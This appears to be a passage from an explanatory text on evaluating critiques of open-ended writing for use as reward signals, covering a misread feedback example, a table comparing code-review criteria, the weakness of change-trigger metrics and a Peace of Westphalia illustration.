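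No reward depended on whether the feedback was true. Stahl and colleagues' example of poor feedback concerns a story in which Doug and Molly find a stray dog, advertise for its owner without success, and keep it. According to the feedback, it is unclear why they posted an ad if they decided to keep the dog. Stahl and colleagues say this feedback lacks priority and actionability, but it is also a misreading, since the couple kept the dog because nobody claimed it. Critiques of open-ended text can contain plain errors like this as well as differences of taste, and a careful reader can catch the errors without a test. Stahl and colleagues also warn that rewards based on a group's consensus may push writers towards one culturally specific idea of good writing.

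### How each criterion fares

| Criterion | On open-ended text |
|---|---|
| Says what the problem is | Carries over |
| Points to an exact place | Changes meaning: the place may be a passage, a relation between passages or the whole text |
| Implies a change | Changes meaning: a direction can be enough for a writer, and a judge may need no change at all |
| Is correct | Carries over for facts and misreadings, but becomes a forecast of readers' reactions for taste |
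| Leads to a change nearby | Fails when the writer starts again |

A change trigger counts a comment as useful if the text near it changes afterwards. If a model rewrites its whole answer, the trigger therefore marks every comment as useful, including any that the rewrite did not address. HelpSteer3 avoids this problem by comparing comments with the editor's summary, but this works only because a person wrote down what they had changed and why.

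Critiques of the same answer can need different treatment. Suppose a chatbot explains the Peace of Westphalia and gives its date as 1684. One reader writes, "It was signed in 1648." Another writes, "This lists events without explaining why the war ended." The code review criteria apply almost unchanged to the first comment, because it concerns a specific error, supplies the correction and can be checked against a source. The second comment doesn't concern any single passage or imply a particular edit, yet it may describe the more serious fault. A filter that applied the same criteria to both would keep the first comment and discard the second. A better filter would separate the factual comments from the rest and check them, then judge the others by whether they give a reason and whether the problem matters to the text as a whole.
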